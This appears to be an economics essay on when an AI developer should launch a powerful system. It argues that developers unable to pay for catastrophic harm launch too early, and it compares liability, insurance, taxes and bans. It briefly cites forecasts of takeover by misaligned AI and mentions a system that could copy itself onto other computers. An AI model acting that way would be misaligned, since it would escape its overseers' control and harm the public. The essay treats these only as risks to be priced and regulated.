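# Private and social option value when AI catastrophes exceed liability and insurance

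## The launch decision and the value of waiting

An AI developer that has built a powerful new system has to decide when to launch it. Launch here means the step that is hard to undo, either public release or wide use within the company. The developer can launch immediately and start earning, or test the system for some months first. If testing shows that the system is dangerous, the developer can repair it or drop it before it harms anyone.

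The option value of waiting is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, compared with the best choice available today. A developer and the rest of society can value a delayed launch very differently. If a dangerous system could do more harm than its developer could pay for or insure, most of the harm that a delay avoids would have fallen on other people. The developer then gains much less from waiting than society does, and may launch too early. Liability, compulsory insurance, a charge at launch and mandatory official approval are all attempts to correct this, and judging any of them requires knowing what waiting is worth to both the developer and society.

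### Why delay a launch that looks worthwhile

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, called the usual investment rule incorrect for projects that a firm can postpone but cannot reverse. Under that rule, a firm goes ahead if a project's total expected income, discounted for time, exceeds its cost.

A hypothetical firm has a product ready for sale. The product is equally likely to be sound and earn $100 million or to be faulty and do $60 million of damage, which the firm pays for. The firm cannot recall the product once it is on sale. Launching today is worth $20 million on average (half of $100 million minus half of $60 million). Because this value is positive, the usual rule favours launching.

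Now suppose that a year of testing would cost $10 million and show for certain whether the product is faulty. The firm would then launch only a sound product, so waiting is worth half of $100 million, less the $10 million, or $40 million. Launching now is worth $20 million, so the option value of waiting is the difference, $20 million. This value comes from the firm's ability to avoid launching a faulty product. It doesn't depend on the firm being averse to risk, since the calculation uses plain averages.

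Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gave the general form of the gain. Write E for the probability-weighted average over both branches. Then:

value of the information = E[max(launch, hold back)] − max(E[launch], E[hold back])

In the first term, the firm learns before it chooses, so its expected payoff is the average of $100 million and zero, which is $50 million. In the second, it chooses before it learns, and the best it can do is $20 million. The information is worth the difference, $30 million. This value can never be negative, because a firm that learns first can still make the choice it would have made without the information. Subtracting the $10 million cost of waiting leaves the $20 million found above.

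If the test cost more than $30 million, the firm should launch at once. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) states the rule that a firm should invest only when deferring costs more than the expected value of the information that waiting would bring. Pindyck's example has a similar threshold. A widget factory costs $800 to build and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, and next year the price will change permanently to either $150 or $50, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building today is worth $300 and waiting to see the price is worth $386, so the option to wait is worth $86. But if the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build immediately, because the lost year of sales would outweigh the chance of avoiding a bad investment.

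### Three conditions for waiting to have value

Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve trace the literature on irreversible investment to uncertainty, irreversibility and some freedom over timing. These factors are more useful to someone judging a launch as conditions to check.

Waiting has value only if the launch is hard to reverse. If the firm in the example could recall a faulty product at no cost before it did any damage, it would launch today and expect $50 million, and testing first would only waste money. Most real decisions are partly reversible. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, notes that a forest cleared for farming may grow back, though with different ecological features. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, treat AI similarly. In their model, a disaster may reveal that the technology is harmful, and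 each sector of the economy that has adopted it then has some probability of being unable to stop using it. Their example is the use of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to reverse even after it became clear that students were learning less.

Waiting is also worthwhile only if the firm learns something from it. A year that reveals nothing costs the firm $10 million and leaves it with the same gamble, now worth only $10 million. As the OECD says, delay gains nothing when further study will not reduce ignorance. The case for waiting can disappear when the only way to learn is to commit, as Charlier found in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms as the example. AI developers might make the same argument about some risks, if these appear only when millions of people use a system.

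One option is to launch on a small scale first. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, modelled a company that can deploy an AI system, wait, or run a limited pilot, and found that a pilot beats waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. The model assumes that the company can abandon the pilot and so risks only the pilot's cost. This is reasonable for a company buying office software, but much less safe for a developer whose system might do serious harm even in a trial.

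Finally, the decider must be willing to act on what it learns. If a firm would launch whatever the test showed, the $10 million it paid for the test has no effect on its decision. Fisher ties this condition to the previous one, since the freedom to postpone and the learning are each valuable only because the decider has the other. Willingness to act is probably the condition most at risk in an AI launch. A developer that would not pay for the harm, or that fears a rival will launch first, may launch despite a bad test result.

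Even when all three conditions hold, waiting can do lasting damage. In the OECD's example of climate policy, a government that delays avoids spending money it could not recover on controls it may not need, but it allows further warming that it may be unable to reverse. Similarly, delaying an AI system might delay a medical treatment, and the deaths that earlier treatment would have prevented would count against waiting.

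### Whose loss enters the sum

The idea of option value grew up in two branches of economics, with different assumptions about who suffers if things go wrong.

The environmental branch came first. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can, in important cases, lower the net benefit of an activity, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict it. Claude Henry made the same point about irreversible decisions in the same year. The typical problem is whether a government should develop or preserve a tract of wild land. The OECD gives the example of a forest whose value as farmland is certain but whose value as forest is not, because it may hold useful genetic information. Waiting and then preserving the forest yields 320 units of benefit if the information turns out to be valuable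 and 60 if it does not, while waiting and then clearing it yields 140 either way. Waiting therefore makes it possible to preserve the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, whereas clearing it today gives up any chance of the 320.

*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) gave the investment branch its standard form. The book is about when firms should buy equipment, hire workers or develop products. Its central comparison is between a project that a firm can postpone and a call option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. The firm uses up its option when it invests.

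Fisher argued that the two models are formally equivalent, so environmental economists can borrow freely from the larger investment literature. The OECD, citing Traeger (2014), treats the two values as distinct but related. Some of the difference comes from whether the cost of waiting is subtracted. In the product example, Fisher's formula gives the $30 million value of information, while Pindyck's comparison of waiting with investing today gives the $20 million left after that cost, which is the figure that matters for a launch.

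The formula works with any set of gains and losses, however, and the two branches count different ones. Environmental economists typically imagine a public decision-maker who subtracts the environmental costs of development, whoever bears them. Investment economists imagine a firm that counts its own revenue and sunk costs, so if the price of widgets falls, it counts only the factory owners' losses. Tewari's model of AI adoption is of the second kind. In it, the danger of deploying too early is that the company ends up with an outdated system.

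An AI developer is a private firm making a decision with public consequences, so neither assumption fits. If the $60 million of damage in the product example falls on the firm's neighbours and they cannot recover it, launching today becomes worth $50 million to the firm. Testing first is still worth $40 million to it, so it launches. For the firm and its neighbours together, testing first is still better by $20 million.

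Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, cite Krutilla's argument that private markets are likely to preserve less wild land than is best for society. Zeitouni and Freeman (1998), in *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource*, later put this problem into an option model. They first let a planner choose both the timing and the scale of a development with uncertain environmental costs. When private decision-makers made one or both choices instead, they built more than was socially optimal. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a similar result for AI, where firms that bear only part of the damage from a disaster can adopt the technology too fast. The firms may also adopt it in the wrong order, because the uses that harm society most may do little harm to the adopter. For example, disinformation on social media could be ruinous for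 a democracy but profitable for the platform that carries it.

Evidence on the size of option values in practice is scarce and mixed. The OECD reports a survey by Corrigan and colleagues (2008) about water quality improvements at Clear Lake, Iowa, in which the 158 respondents put the cost of giving up a year of learning before the improvements went ahead at more than 75%, on average, of what they would pay for the improvements. It also reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), which found that uncertainty justified conserving more forest but mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. If AI resembles the Costa Rican case, most of the error in a developer's launch timing will come from the harm that the developer leaves out of its decision.

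### How a loss goes unpaid

An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who are not party to it, and that the decider neither pays nor receives. A household that burns damp wood saves money on fuel while its neighbours breathe the smoke. Courts can shift this cost back to the household by making it pay for the harm, and a household that expects to pay has a reason to buy dry wood.

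This works only up to the amount the injurer can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, used the term judgment-proof for people and firms that cannot pay in full what they legally owe for harm they caused, because it exceeds their assets and any liability insurance. An uninsured driver with $5,000 in savings pays the same whether a crash does $50,000 or $500,000 of harm, so the law gives the driver no extra reason to avoid the worse crash. For a company, the limit is its reachable assets, meaning what a court could in practice collect from it.

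Insurance can raise that limit, but not for every kind of loss. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) describe the standard model of insurance as the pooling of risks across a large population. This works well for kitchen fires, because they damage a few houses at a time and the other households' premiums cover the damage. Ordinary home policies exclude war, which can destroy a whole city's houses at once. A loss is uninsurable if it is so large, correlated or hard to price that private insurers will not cover it. An AI catastrophe could easily be both an externality and an uninsurable loss, caused by a judgment-proof company.

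It helps to ask why a given loss would go unpaid, because the remedies differ:

- No law assigns it. The smoke from the damp wood may be perfectly legal, and then the neighbours have no claim however rich the household is. A legislature can change that.
- The payer is bankrupt. The law is clear and the court has ruled, but the money is not there. Raising the damages does nothing to someone who already cannot pay them, so someone has to secure the money in advance or prevent the harm.
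- No court or claimant is left. A large enough catastrophe could destroy the legal system or kill the victims along with everyone who might sue on their behalf. No payment due after the event can deter a developer from causing such a loss.

Legal scholars have drawn related distinctions. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, listed separately the chance that an injurer could not pay and the chance that it would never be sued. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, complain that later writers used "disappearing defendant" and "judgment proof injurer" as synonyms, although a disappearing defendant has escaped the court and a judgment proof injurer has run out of money. Better investigation may find a defendant who has disappeared, but it cannot help if the court no longer exists.

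Designing a measure to correct launch timing therefore starts with estimating what waiting is worth to society. The test case here is a hypothetical system with a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion loss. The next step is to estimate what the same wait is worth to a developer that could pay only a small part of that loss. The measure has to make up the difference, so the choice among liability, near-miss damages, insurance, upfront charges and approval depends on how much of that difference each can supply. The measure also has to work under competition, because a developer that would wait if it were alone may still launch when a rival is about to.

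## Working out what waiting is worth to society

From here on, the example is the hypothetical system with a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion loss. The system will bring society $2 trillion of benefit, including the developer's profit, if it is safe, and no benefit if it is dangerous. Waiting a year would reduce the benefit by 5%, and tests during that year would show for certain whether the system is dangerous.

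### Launch now or wait a year

Launching now has a 99% chance of bringing $2 trillion and a 1% chance of causing a $20 trillion loss. Multiplying each amount by its probability gives an expected gain of $1,980 billion and an expected harm of $200 billion. Launching now is therefore worth $1,780 billion on average, so a government that had to choose today between launching and never launching should launch.

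If the developer waits, it will launch only a safe system. Society then has a 99% chance of getting 95% of the $2 trillion, for an expected value of $1,881 billion. In the other 1% of cases, the developer drops the system and nobody gains or loses. Launching now has an expected value of $1,780 billion, so the option value of waiting is $101 billion. This equals the $200 billion of expected harm that waiting avoids, minus the $99 billion of expected benefit it gives up.

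This assumes that a dangerous system is worthless once the developer has found the danger. If the developer could repair it within the year, waiting would be worth another $19 billion.

To get a general rule, write p for the chance of danger, B for the benefit of a safe system, L for the loss from a dangerous one and c for the share of the benefit that delay costs. Then:

launching now = (1 − p)B − pL

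waiting = (1 − c)(1 − p)B

Waiting is better if the expected harm it avoids, pL, exceeds the expected benefit it gives up, c(1 − p)B. Dividing both by (1 − p)L gives:

p / (1 − p) > c × B / L

The left-hand side is the odds of danger. In the running example the right-hand side is 0.05 × 2/20, or 0.005, so society should wait if the chance of danger is above about 0.5%. If the possible loss were $2 trillion instead of $20 trillion, the threshold would be nearly 5%. A developer that counts only its own profits and payments would usually have a much higher threshold.

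If the chance of danger is above about 9%, launching now does more expected harm than good, so the option value of waiting is measured against not launching at all, which is worth zero. This option value peaks at about $1.7 trillion when the chance of danger is about 9%. It falls as the chance rises further because the developer is increasingly likely to drop the system after the year of waiting.

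### When the test misses some dangers

Real tests will miss some dangerous systems. Suppose a year's testing catches half of them and passes every safe system. Tests that fail safe systems are mainly a problem for official approval. There is now a 0.5% chance that the developer waits, sees a pass and launches a dangerous system. This leaves $100 billion of expected harm, so the launch is worth $1,880 billion when it happens. If the 5% cost of delay is an ordinary discount for time, it reduces a postponed loss as well as a postponed benefit, and waiting is worth $1,786 billion today. The gain from waiting falls from $101 billion to about $6 billion.

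If the test catches fewer than about 47% of dangerous systems, waiting is not worthwhile, even though the test would sometimes prevent a catastrophe. These figures depend on what the 5% represents. If the 5% is a permanent loss of benefit and a later catastrophe is not discounted, the gain from waiting is only $1 billion and the break-even detection rate rises to 49.5%.

The speed of testing matters as well as its accuracy. A test that caught half of dangerous systems in three months, at a cost of 1.25% of the benefit, would be worth nearly $77 billion. But repeating a weak test may not be worthwhile. After a system passes the year-long test, its chance of being dangerous has fallen to about 0.5%. A second year of testing that caught half of the remaining dangerous systems would leave society about $47 billion worse off than launching after the first year.

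A fixed launch date is therefore a poor plan if results arrive along the way. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models a series of safety tests on an AI system far more capable than people. A new test takes place each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. Such tests can identify a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, the best policy in the model is to launch early after repeated passes and delay after repeated failures.

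### When danger shows only in use

If the danger in the running example appeared only in use, society would learn nothing from a year in the laboratory and would lose 5% of $1,780 billion, or $89 billion.

Society might learn more from a limited release. Suppose the developer releases the system to a tenth of its eventual users for a year, which exposes society to a tenth of the loss and is certain to reveal any danger. Society gets a tenth of the first year's benefit, so the delay costs 4.5% instead of 5%, and the expected harm is $20 billion. The limited release is worth $1,871 billion, $91 billion more than a full launch.

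The trial beats a full launch only if it exposes society to less than about 55% of the full loss. A faulty tutoring program probably does harm roughly in proportion to the number of pupils using it, but a system that could copy itself onto other computers might cause the full loss even in a trial with a few hundred users.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, showed that learning through use can even justify faster adoption. In the model, a planner decides how much of the economy should adopt AI in each of two periods. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit and, if AI turns out to be harmful, damage that exceeds the benefit. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted AI, so it ranges from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

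Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4 and the weight on the second period is 0.9. Without learning, the planner would adopt AI only if the chance of harm was below 25%. If adoption is reversible and the planner learns from it, adopting everywhere at once is worthwhile at any chance below about 39%, because the planner can abandon a harmful technology after one bad period. (The formula in the January 2024 draft would give 61%, but it contains a sign error, and 39% follows from the draft's own payoffs.) If adoption is irreversible, the planner can still learn by adopting AI in only part of the economy at first. At a 20% chance of harm, the planner starts with about 69% of the economy, rather than all of it as in the case without learning, and at 28% with about 42% rather than none.

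The case for hurrying adoption disappears if researchers can find the harm in a laboratory. In the model, learning in the laboratory does not change first-period adoption when adoption is reversible, and can only slow it when adoption is irreversible.

Gans had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. A society might reasonably accept one bad period of such harms in order to learn. But in the running example, a full launch that reveals the danger also causes the $20 trillion loss, so learning by use supports a small trial rather than a fast launch. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans also prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, because they can reveal harms while it is still possible to limit them.

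Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, found that a planner should skip a trial of an AI system if the expected harm to outsiders is small relative to the benefit. Otherwise, the planner should test the system on a sample of users. The sample should be larger when the information is more valuable and smaller when the trial itself does more harm. Their model assumes that the planner can withdraw the system afterwards. Their real-world example is Project Glasswing, a restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026.

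Some side effects might appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time, so neither waiting nor a quick trial would reveal them. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for this in *Technology Speed Limits*. They studied a regulator who does not know how a firm learns or exactly what it wants, and found that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the technology can spread in each period and revising the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator need not worry about a firm that stays below the cap, because firms in the model are more eager to expand than society is, so if one holds back, society would want it to.

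### Spreading a technology through the economy

The running example has a single launch, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman model a technology that spreads through many sectors over decades. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may lead to a disaster at some unknown date. If the disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capability, and some of them cannot switch back. The planner maximises average output minus damage, discounted for time. Learning depends only on time, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come, no matter how few sectors have adopted the new technology.

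A sector should switch when the extra output it would gain now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with the technology after a disaster. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should switch first. The others should follow as years pass without a disaster and the chance of one falls. Gradual adoption is best because a disaster would leave many sectors stuck with the technology at the same time if they had all switched at once.

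In the numerical example, the technology initially has a 20% chance of ever causing a disaster. If it will cause one, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The chance that a disaster will ever happen falls to about 8% after 20 years without one, and to about 3% after 40. The best adoption path starts slowly and then accelerates. It reaches every sector in about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8% a year.

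The rule from the running example helps to explain why a better technology should spread more slowly. Faster growth raises the benefit and the damage together, so the ratio of B to L stays about the same. But it reduces c, the share of the benefit lost by waiting a year, because more of the benefit lies far in the future. At the example's 4% discount rate, society loses about 1.4% of the value of the new technology's future output by waiting a year if growth is 2.6%, but only 0.2% if growth is 3.8%.

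This result holds only if damage grows with capability. In *Online Appendix*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also analyze fixed damage, and find that faster growth then speeds up adoption. They consider growing damage more realistic for AI, which seems right for misuse, since a criminal can do more with a more capable model. Even with growing damage, faster growth can speed up adoption in the early years. The 40-year and 60-year paths also depend on society learning nothing from earlier adoption, an assumption Gans dropped.

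Firms that bear only part of the damage switch too soon because they apply the planner's test to their own share alone. In one illustration, Acemoglu and Lensman set each firm's share at the square root of the damage to society. A firm whose use of the technology could do damage equal to four times the sector's output then acts as if the damage were only twice that output.

A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each sector, equal to the expected damage that firms there ignore. A single rate would be easier because it doesn't require detailed knowledge of every sector, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. Suppose a disaster at a social media firm would do 5 in total damage, of which the firm would bear 1, while a disaster at a logistics firm would do 2, all of which the firm would bear. The planner wants the logistics firm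 to adopt first. A uniform tax delays both firms, but the social media firm still adopts first because it has less to lose.

A uniform tax can reproduce the planner's choices only if the firms with the most to lose are also those that could do society the most damage. Otherwise, the government can ban the most harmful uses until a set date and leave the rest unrestricted. Acemoglu and Lensman found that such a ban can always improve on no regulation when firms bear only part of the damage, and that combining it with a tax generally works better than either alone.

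### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 62 million a year, and expects a sufficiently advanced AI could prevent many of these deaths. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average without such a system and 1,400 years with it. Launching immediately then raises their life expectancy unless it has more than about a 97% chance of killing everyone.

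That calculation compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom adds the option of doing more safety work first, the best delay is often between a few months and a few years. The best delay is short if safety improves very fast, because the risk is soon low, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest when safety improves at a rate between these extremes.

These results depend heavily on a small chance of an extremely long life. The best delays get longer if later years of life count for less than earlier ones. The calculation also leaves out the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct, and counting them would strengthen the case for waiting.

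Counting lives could easily reverse the answer in the running example. If an analyst values a life at $5 million (an arbitrary figure), the $101 billion gain from waiting disappears once a year's delay causes about 20,000 extra deaths that the $2 trillion did not already include. That is about one in 3,000 of the deaths worldwide in a year. But the analyst has to value lives lost in a catastrophe the same way. At $5 million each, 4 million deaths would account for the whole $20 trillion loss, and many of the AI disasters people fear would kill far more.

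A delay can also have side effects that can't be expressed as a percentage of the benefit. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could go wrong. For example, development might move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI capabilities jump when it ends.

### Reporting a range

The inputs that matter most are also the least certain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites estimates of the probability of catastrophe from 5% to 75%. The highest, from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, is the chance of losing control of AI during a rapid burst of progress. Samotsvety Forecasting gave 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers found medians of 5% to 10%. None of these is the chance that a particular system is dangerous on its launch date, which is the probability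 needed to decide whether to launch it.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends stating any such probability with its time horizon, assumptions about deployment, evidence and exact outcome. It also keeps the probability of a disaster separate from the average loss if one happens. An analyst should keep them separate here too, because people who agree on the probability may still disagree about the value of lives or whether to count future generations.

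The rate of learning may be the hardest input to estimate. Gan modelled a developer that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without reaching any stage of development more than a year late. In the main scenario, this is impossible if the productivity of safety research is below 57% of the central assumption. One plan, spending a year only on safety research and then resuming development, works only if productivity is at least 69% of that assumption. At 69%, it leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% in the full-speed benchmark. A regulator that wants to guarantee both limits therefore has to plan for the lowest productivity it cannot rule out, because a plan based on average productivity could exceed one of them.

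This table reports the uncertainty for a launch decision. It gives the social value of waiting a year, in billions of dollars, assuming a perfect test and the running example's benefit and cost of delay. A negative number means that society should launch at once.

| Chance of danger | $2 trillion loss | $20 trillion loss | $200 trillion loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | −98 | −80 | 100 |
| 1% | −79 | 101 | 1,881 |
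| 5% | 5 | 905 | 1,805 |

The analyst should also report the break-even points, such as the 0.5% chance of danger and the 47% detection rate. People who cannot agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below 0.5%.

An analyst who can put rough weights on different chances of danger needs only their weighted average to make the choice, as long as launching now would be better than never launching. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 1.9% are equally likely should value the wait at $101 billion, the same as someone who is sure the chance is 1%.

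Without such weights, the analyst can compare the worst mistakes. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) ranks rules for funding safety research in this way, by worst regret, the most a rule could fall short of the best choice made with full knowledge. If a safe system would bring $2 trillion and the possible loss is $20 trillion, waiting when the chance of danger is only 0.1% wastes $80 billion, while launching when it is 5% gives up $905 billion, so waiting is the safer mistake. But if a safe system would bring $20 trillion, the unnecessary wait wastes $979 billion and the hasty launch gives up only $50 billion. The analyst therefore needs to vary the benefit as widely as the danger.

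## Working out what waiting is worth to the developer

The developer in the running example faces the same 1% chance of danger as everyone else, but it receives only part of the gains and losses. If the system is safe, the developer earns $200 billion, a tenth of the $2 trillion benefit. If the system is dangerous, the total loss is $20 trillion, but the developer loses only the $100 billion that a court could collect from it. For now, we assume that the developer has no rivals and cares only about its own money.

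Launching now is then worth $197 billion to the developer, which is $198 billion of expected profit minus $1 billion of expected payments. If it waits a year and launches only a safe system, it expects 95% of the $198 billion, or $188.1 billion. Waiting would leave it $8.9 billion worse off, so it launches now. The option value of waiting is $101 billion for society and zero for the developer, because the developer would never use the option.

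The year of testing reduces the developer's expected payments by $1 billion and its expected profit by $9.9 billion. The developer therefore bears a tenth of society's cost of delay but receives only a two-hundredth of the benefit of testing.

### The developer's threshold

To get the developer's general rule, write π for its profit from a safe system and A for the most it could lose from a dangerous one. As before, p is the chance of danger and c is the share of the benefit that delay costs. Then:

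launching now = (1 − p)π − pA

waiting = (1 − c)(1 − p)π

The developer should wait if:

p / (1 − p) > c × π / A

This is society's rule with the total benefit replaced by the developer's profit and the total loss replaced by the developer's payment. The right-hand side is 0.05 × 200/100, or 0.1, so the developer waits only if the chance of danger is above about 9.1%, compared with about 0.5% for society.

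Between those two thresholds, the developer launches when society would prefer it to wait, and society's loss can far exceed the developer's gain. If the chance of danger is 9%, launching at once earns the developer $100 million more than waiting but leaves society about $1.7 trillion worse off.

Society would also accept a much longer test than the developer would. If the cost of delay is proportional to its length, society would wait about two years for a test certain to reveal a 1% danger, while the developer would wait about five weeks. In this example, a regulator that could shorten a reliable test to a month would therefore not need to change the developer's incentives.

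Both sides lose the same share of their benefit by waiting and learn the same thing, so c drops out when their rules are compared. They agree on every launch if:

π / A = B / L

In the running example, the first ratio is 2 and the second is 0.1, so the developer tolerates odds of danger twenty times as high as society does. A less accurate test changes both thresholds but not this factor of twenty. With a test that catches half of dangerous systems, society should wait if the chance of danger is above 0.9%, but the developer waits only if it is above 16%.

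The developer has the right incentive if it bears the same share of the loss as it receives of the benefit. It now receives 10% of the benefit and bears 0.5% of the loss. It wouldn't have to bear the whole loss, but it would have to bear 10%, which is $2 trillion. That share would be higher if delay reduced the developer's profit by a larger percentage than it reduced the benefit to society, as it might if a rival could take its customers.

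Guerreiro and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of AI testing, where the developer feels the harm only as one member of the public, while a planner counts the harm to everybody. When uncertainty about the harm is moderate, the developer releases a system that the planner would test first. After a test, the developer also keeps selling the system over a middle range of bad results for which the planner would withdraw it.

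Making the developer pay for all the harm removes the disagreement in this model. But if the developer's payments cannot exceed its revenue, it may skip the test.

### Why harm beyond a firm's assets drops out

The standard analysis of this problem is Shavell's 1986 paper. In its model, an injurer can spend x on care, and the chance of an accident, q(x), falls as x rises. If an accident causes harm L, the socially best level of care minimises x + q(x)L, the cost of care plus the expected harm. A risk-neutral injurer that is liable for any accident it causes, but has assets of only A, instead minimises x + q(x)A, which does not depend on L.

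Suppose a workshop has $40,000 in assets and a 10% chance of starting a fire that would do $100,000 of damage. Sprinklers costing $3,000 would halve the chance and avoid $5,000 of expected damage, so the workshop ought to install them. But the workshop can't lose more than its assets, so the sprinklers would save it only 5% of $40,000, or $2,000, and it doesn't install them. It would do so if its assets were above $60,000.

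That assumes strict liability, under which an injurer pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would regard sprinklers as proper care, the workshop installs them, because doing so eliminates its entire expected payment of $4,000 (10% of $40,000). Shavell showed more generally that a negligence rule can induce efficient care from an injurer whose assets are smaller than the harm, but that it also fails if the assets are too small, which in this example means below $30,000.

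Shavell separated how much care to take from whether to engage in the activity at all. Suppose the workshop earns $5,000 from the process that might start the fire. Even with sprinklers, the process costs society $8,000 in equipment and expected damage, so the workshop should stop. Under strict liability, it expects to pay only $4,000 and carries on. Under negligence, it spends $3,000 on sprinklers, owes nothing for a fire, and also carries on. Negligence allows too much activity even when the injurer is rich, because a careful injurer never pays for the harm that remains.

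An AI launch involves decisions about both care and activity. Testing and repair are forms of care, and in the running example the developer would spend far too little on them. Halving the chance of danger before an immediate launch would be worth $110 billion to society but only $1.5 billion to the developer, including $1 billion in extra profit from a system more likely to be safe. The activity is launching. If no test were available and the choice were between launching now and never, the developer would launch at any chance of danger up to 67%, while launching would benefit society only if that chance were below about 9%.

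A negligence rule would give the developer a sharper incentive to wait, but not a large enough one in this example. Even if waiting freed the developer from all liability, that would be worth only $1 billion to it, while the delay would lose it $9.9 billion in profit.

The developer is also unlikely to buy enough insurance voluntarily. Shavell gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 in assets who faces a possible $100,000 liability. Seventy percent of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the injurer would otherwise never bear. A risk-neutral injurer therefore buys no cover, and a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets are large enough.

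### When the developer waits too long

The ratio condition can also fail in the other direction. A developer that pays for most of the harm but receives little of the benefit will be too cautious.

Suppose the possible loss is only $50 billion, which the developer can pay in full, and the chance of danger is 30%. Launching now is worth $125 billion to the developer and waiting a year is worth $133 billion, so it waits. For society, launching now is worth $1,385 billion and waiting is worth $1,330 billion, so society loses $55 billion when the developer waits.

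If the developer has $100 billion of assets and receives a tenth of the benefit, it is more cautious than society when the possible loss is below $1 trillion and less cautious when the loss is above that. Ordinary liability can therefore delay useful systems whose faults would be costly but within the developer's means to pay, while doing little to prevent a catastrophe. A measure that slowed all launches would make those delays worse.

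The crossover depends on the captured share, the part of a system's total benefit that the developer receives as profit. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates this share for innovation in general by comparing productivity growth with profit margins in American nonfarm business from 1948 to 2001. Innovators at first kept about 7% of the gain from an innovation as extra profit. Nordhaus assumed that this profit then shrank by about 20% a year as others copied or overtook them, and concluded that innovators captured about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations (range 1.3% to 3.3%). *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extends the analysis to major industries and also finds that the share was tiny.

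A share of 2.2% would reduce the developer's profit in the running example to $44 billion. The developer would still launch at once, but its threshold would fall from 9.1% to 2.2%, and the crossover would rise from $1 trillion to about $4.5 trillion.

The right figure for an AI launch is probably higher than 2.2%. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment, but a developer deciding whether to launch has already spent the research money, so all the income from the launch beyond its running costs counts in favour of launching. The estimate is also an average, and Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to capture a substantial fraction of the value of new products, while farmers and makers of farm equipment have not grown rich from rapid gains in productivity. He also argued that information is hard to profit from because it is cheap to copy, which may apply less to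 an AI system that customers can use only through its developer's computers.

This table assumes a $20 trillion loss and gives the chance of danger above which the developer would wait a year. Society's threshold is 0.5% throughout.

| Most the developer could lose | It captures 10% of the benefit | It captures 2.2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| $10 billion | 50% | 18% |
| $100 billion | 9.1% | 2.2% |
| $500 billion | 2.0% | 0.4% |
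| $2 trillion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

### What a developer could lose besides its assets

A developer that caused a catastrophe would lose more than the money a court collected. Customers might leave, regulators might close its other businesses, and its staff might resign. At a 1% chance of danger, waiting would be worthwhile for the developer only if these losses and the money collected together came to more than $990 billion.

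The owners' total loss, however, cannot exceed the value of the company, because shareholders are not normally liable for its debts. That value already includes the company's reputation and future profits, so losing them does not raise the limit.

The developer's threshold for waiting depends heavily on how we measure the most it could lose. Alphabet, Google's parent company, listed $450 billion of assets and $325 billion of shareholders' equity in its annual report for 2024, when the stock market valued it at more than $2 trillion. If the most Alphabet could lose were its equity, it would wait in the running example when the chance of danger was above about 3%. If its owners expected to lose its whole market value, its threshold would be no higher than society's.

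For a company that mainly sells AI models, market valuation is a less reliable measure of what it could lose in a catastrophe. Much of the valuation is expected profit from the coming launch and others like it, and the $200 billion already includes some of that profit, so the company has less to lose than its valuation suggests. A diversified company might be safer for reasons unrelated to its attitude to AI.

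Developers also partly share a reputation. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry's reputation. Each developer counts only its own part of that damage. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that the prospect of a government bailout can limit what a company expects to lose.

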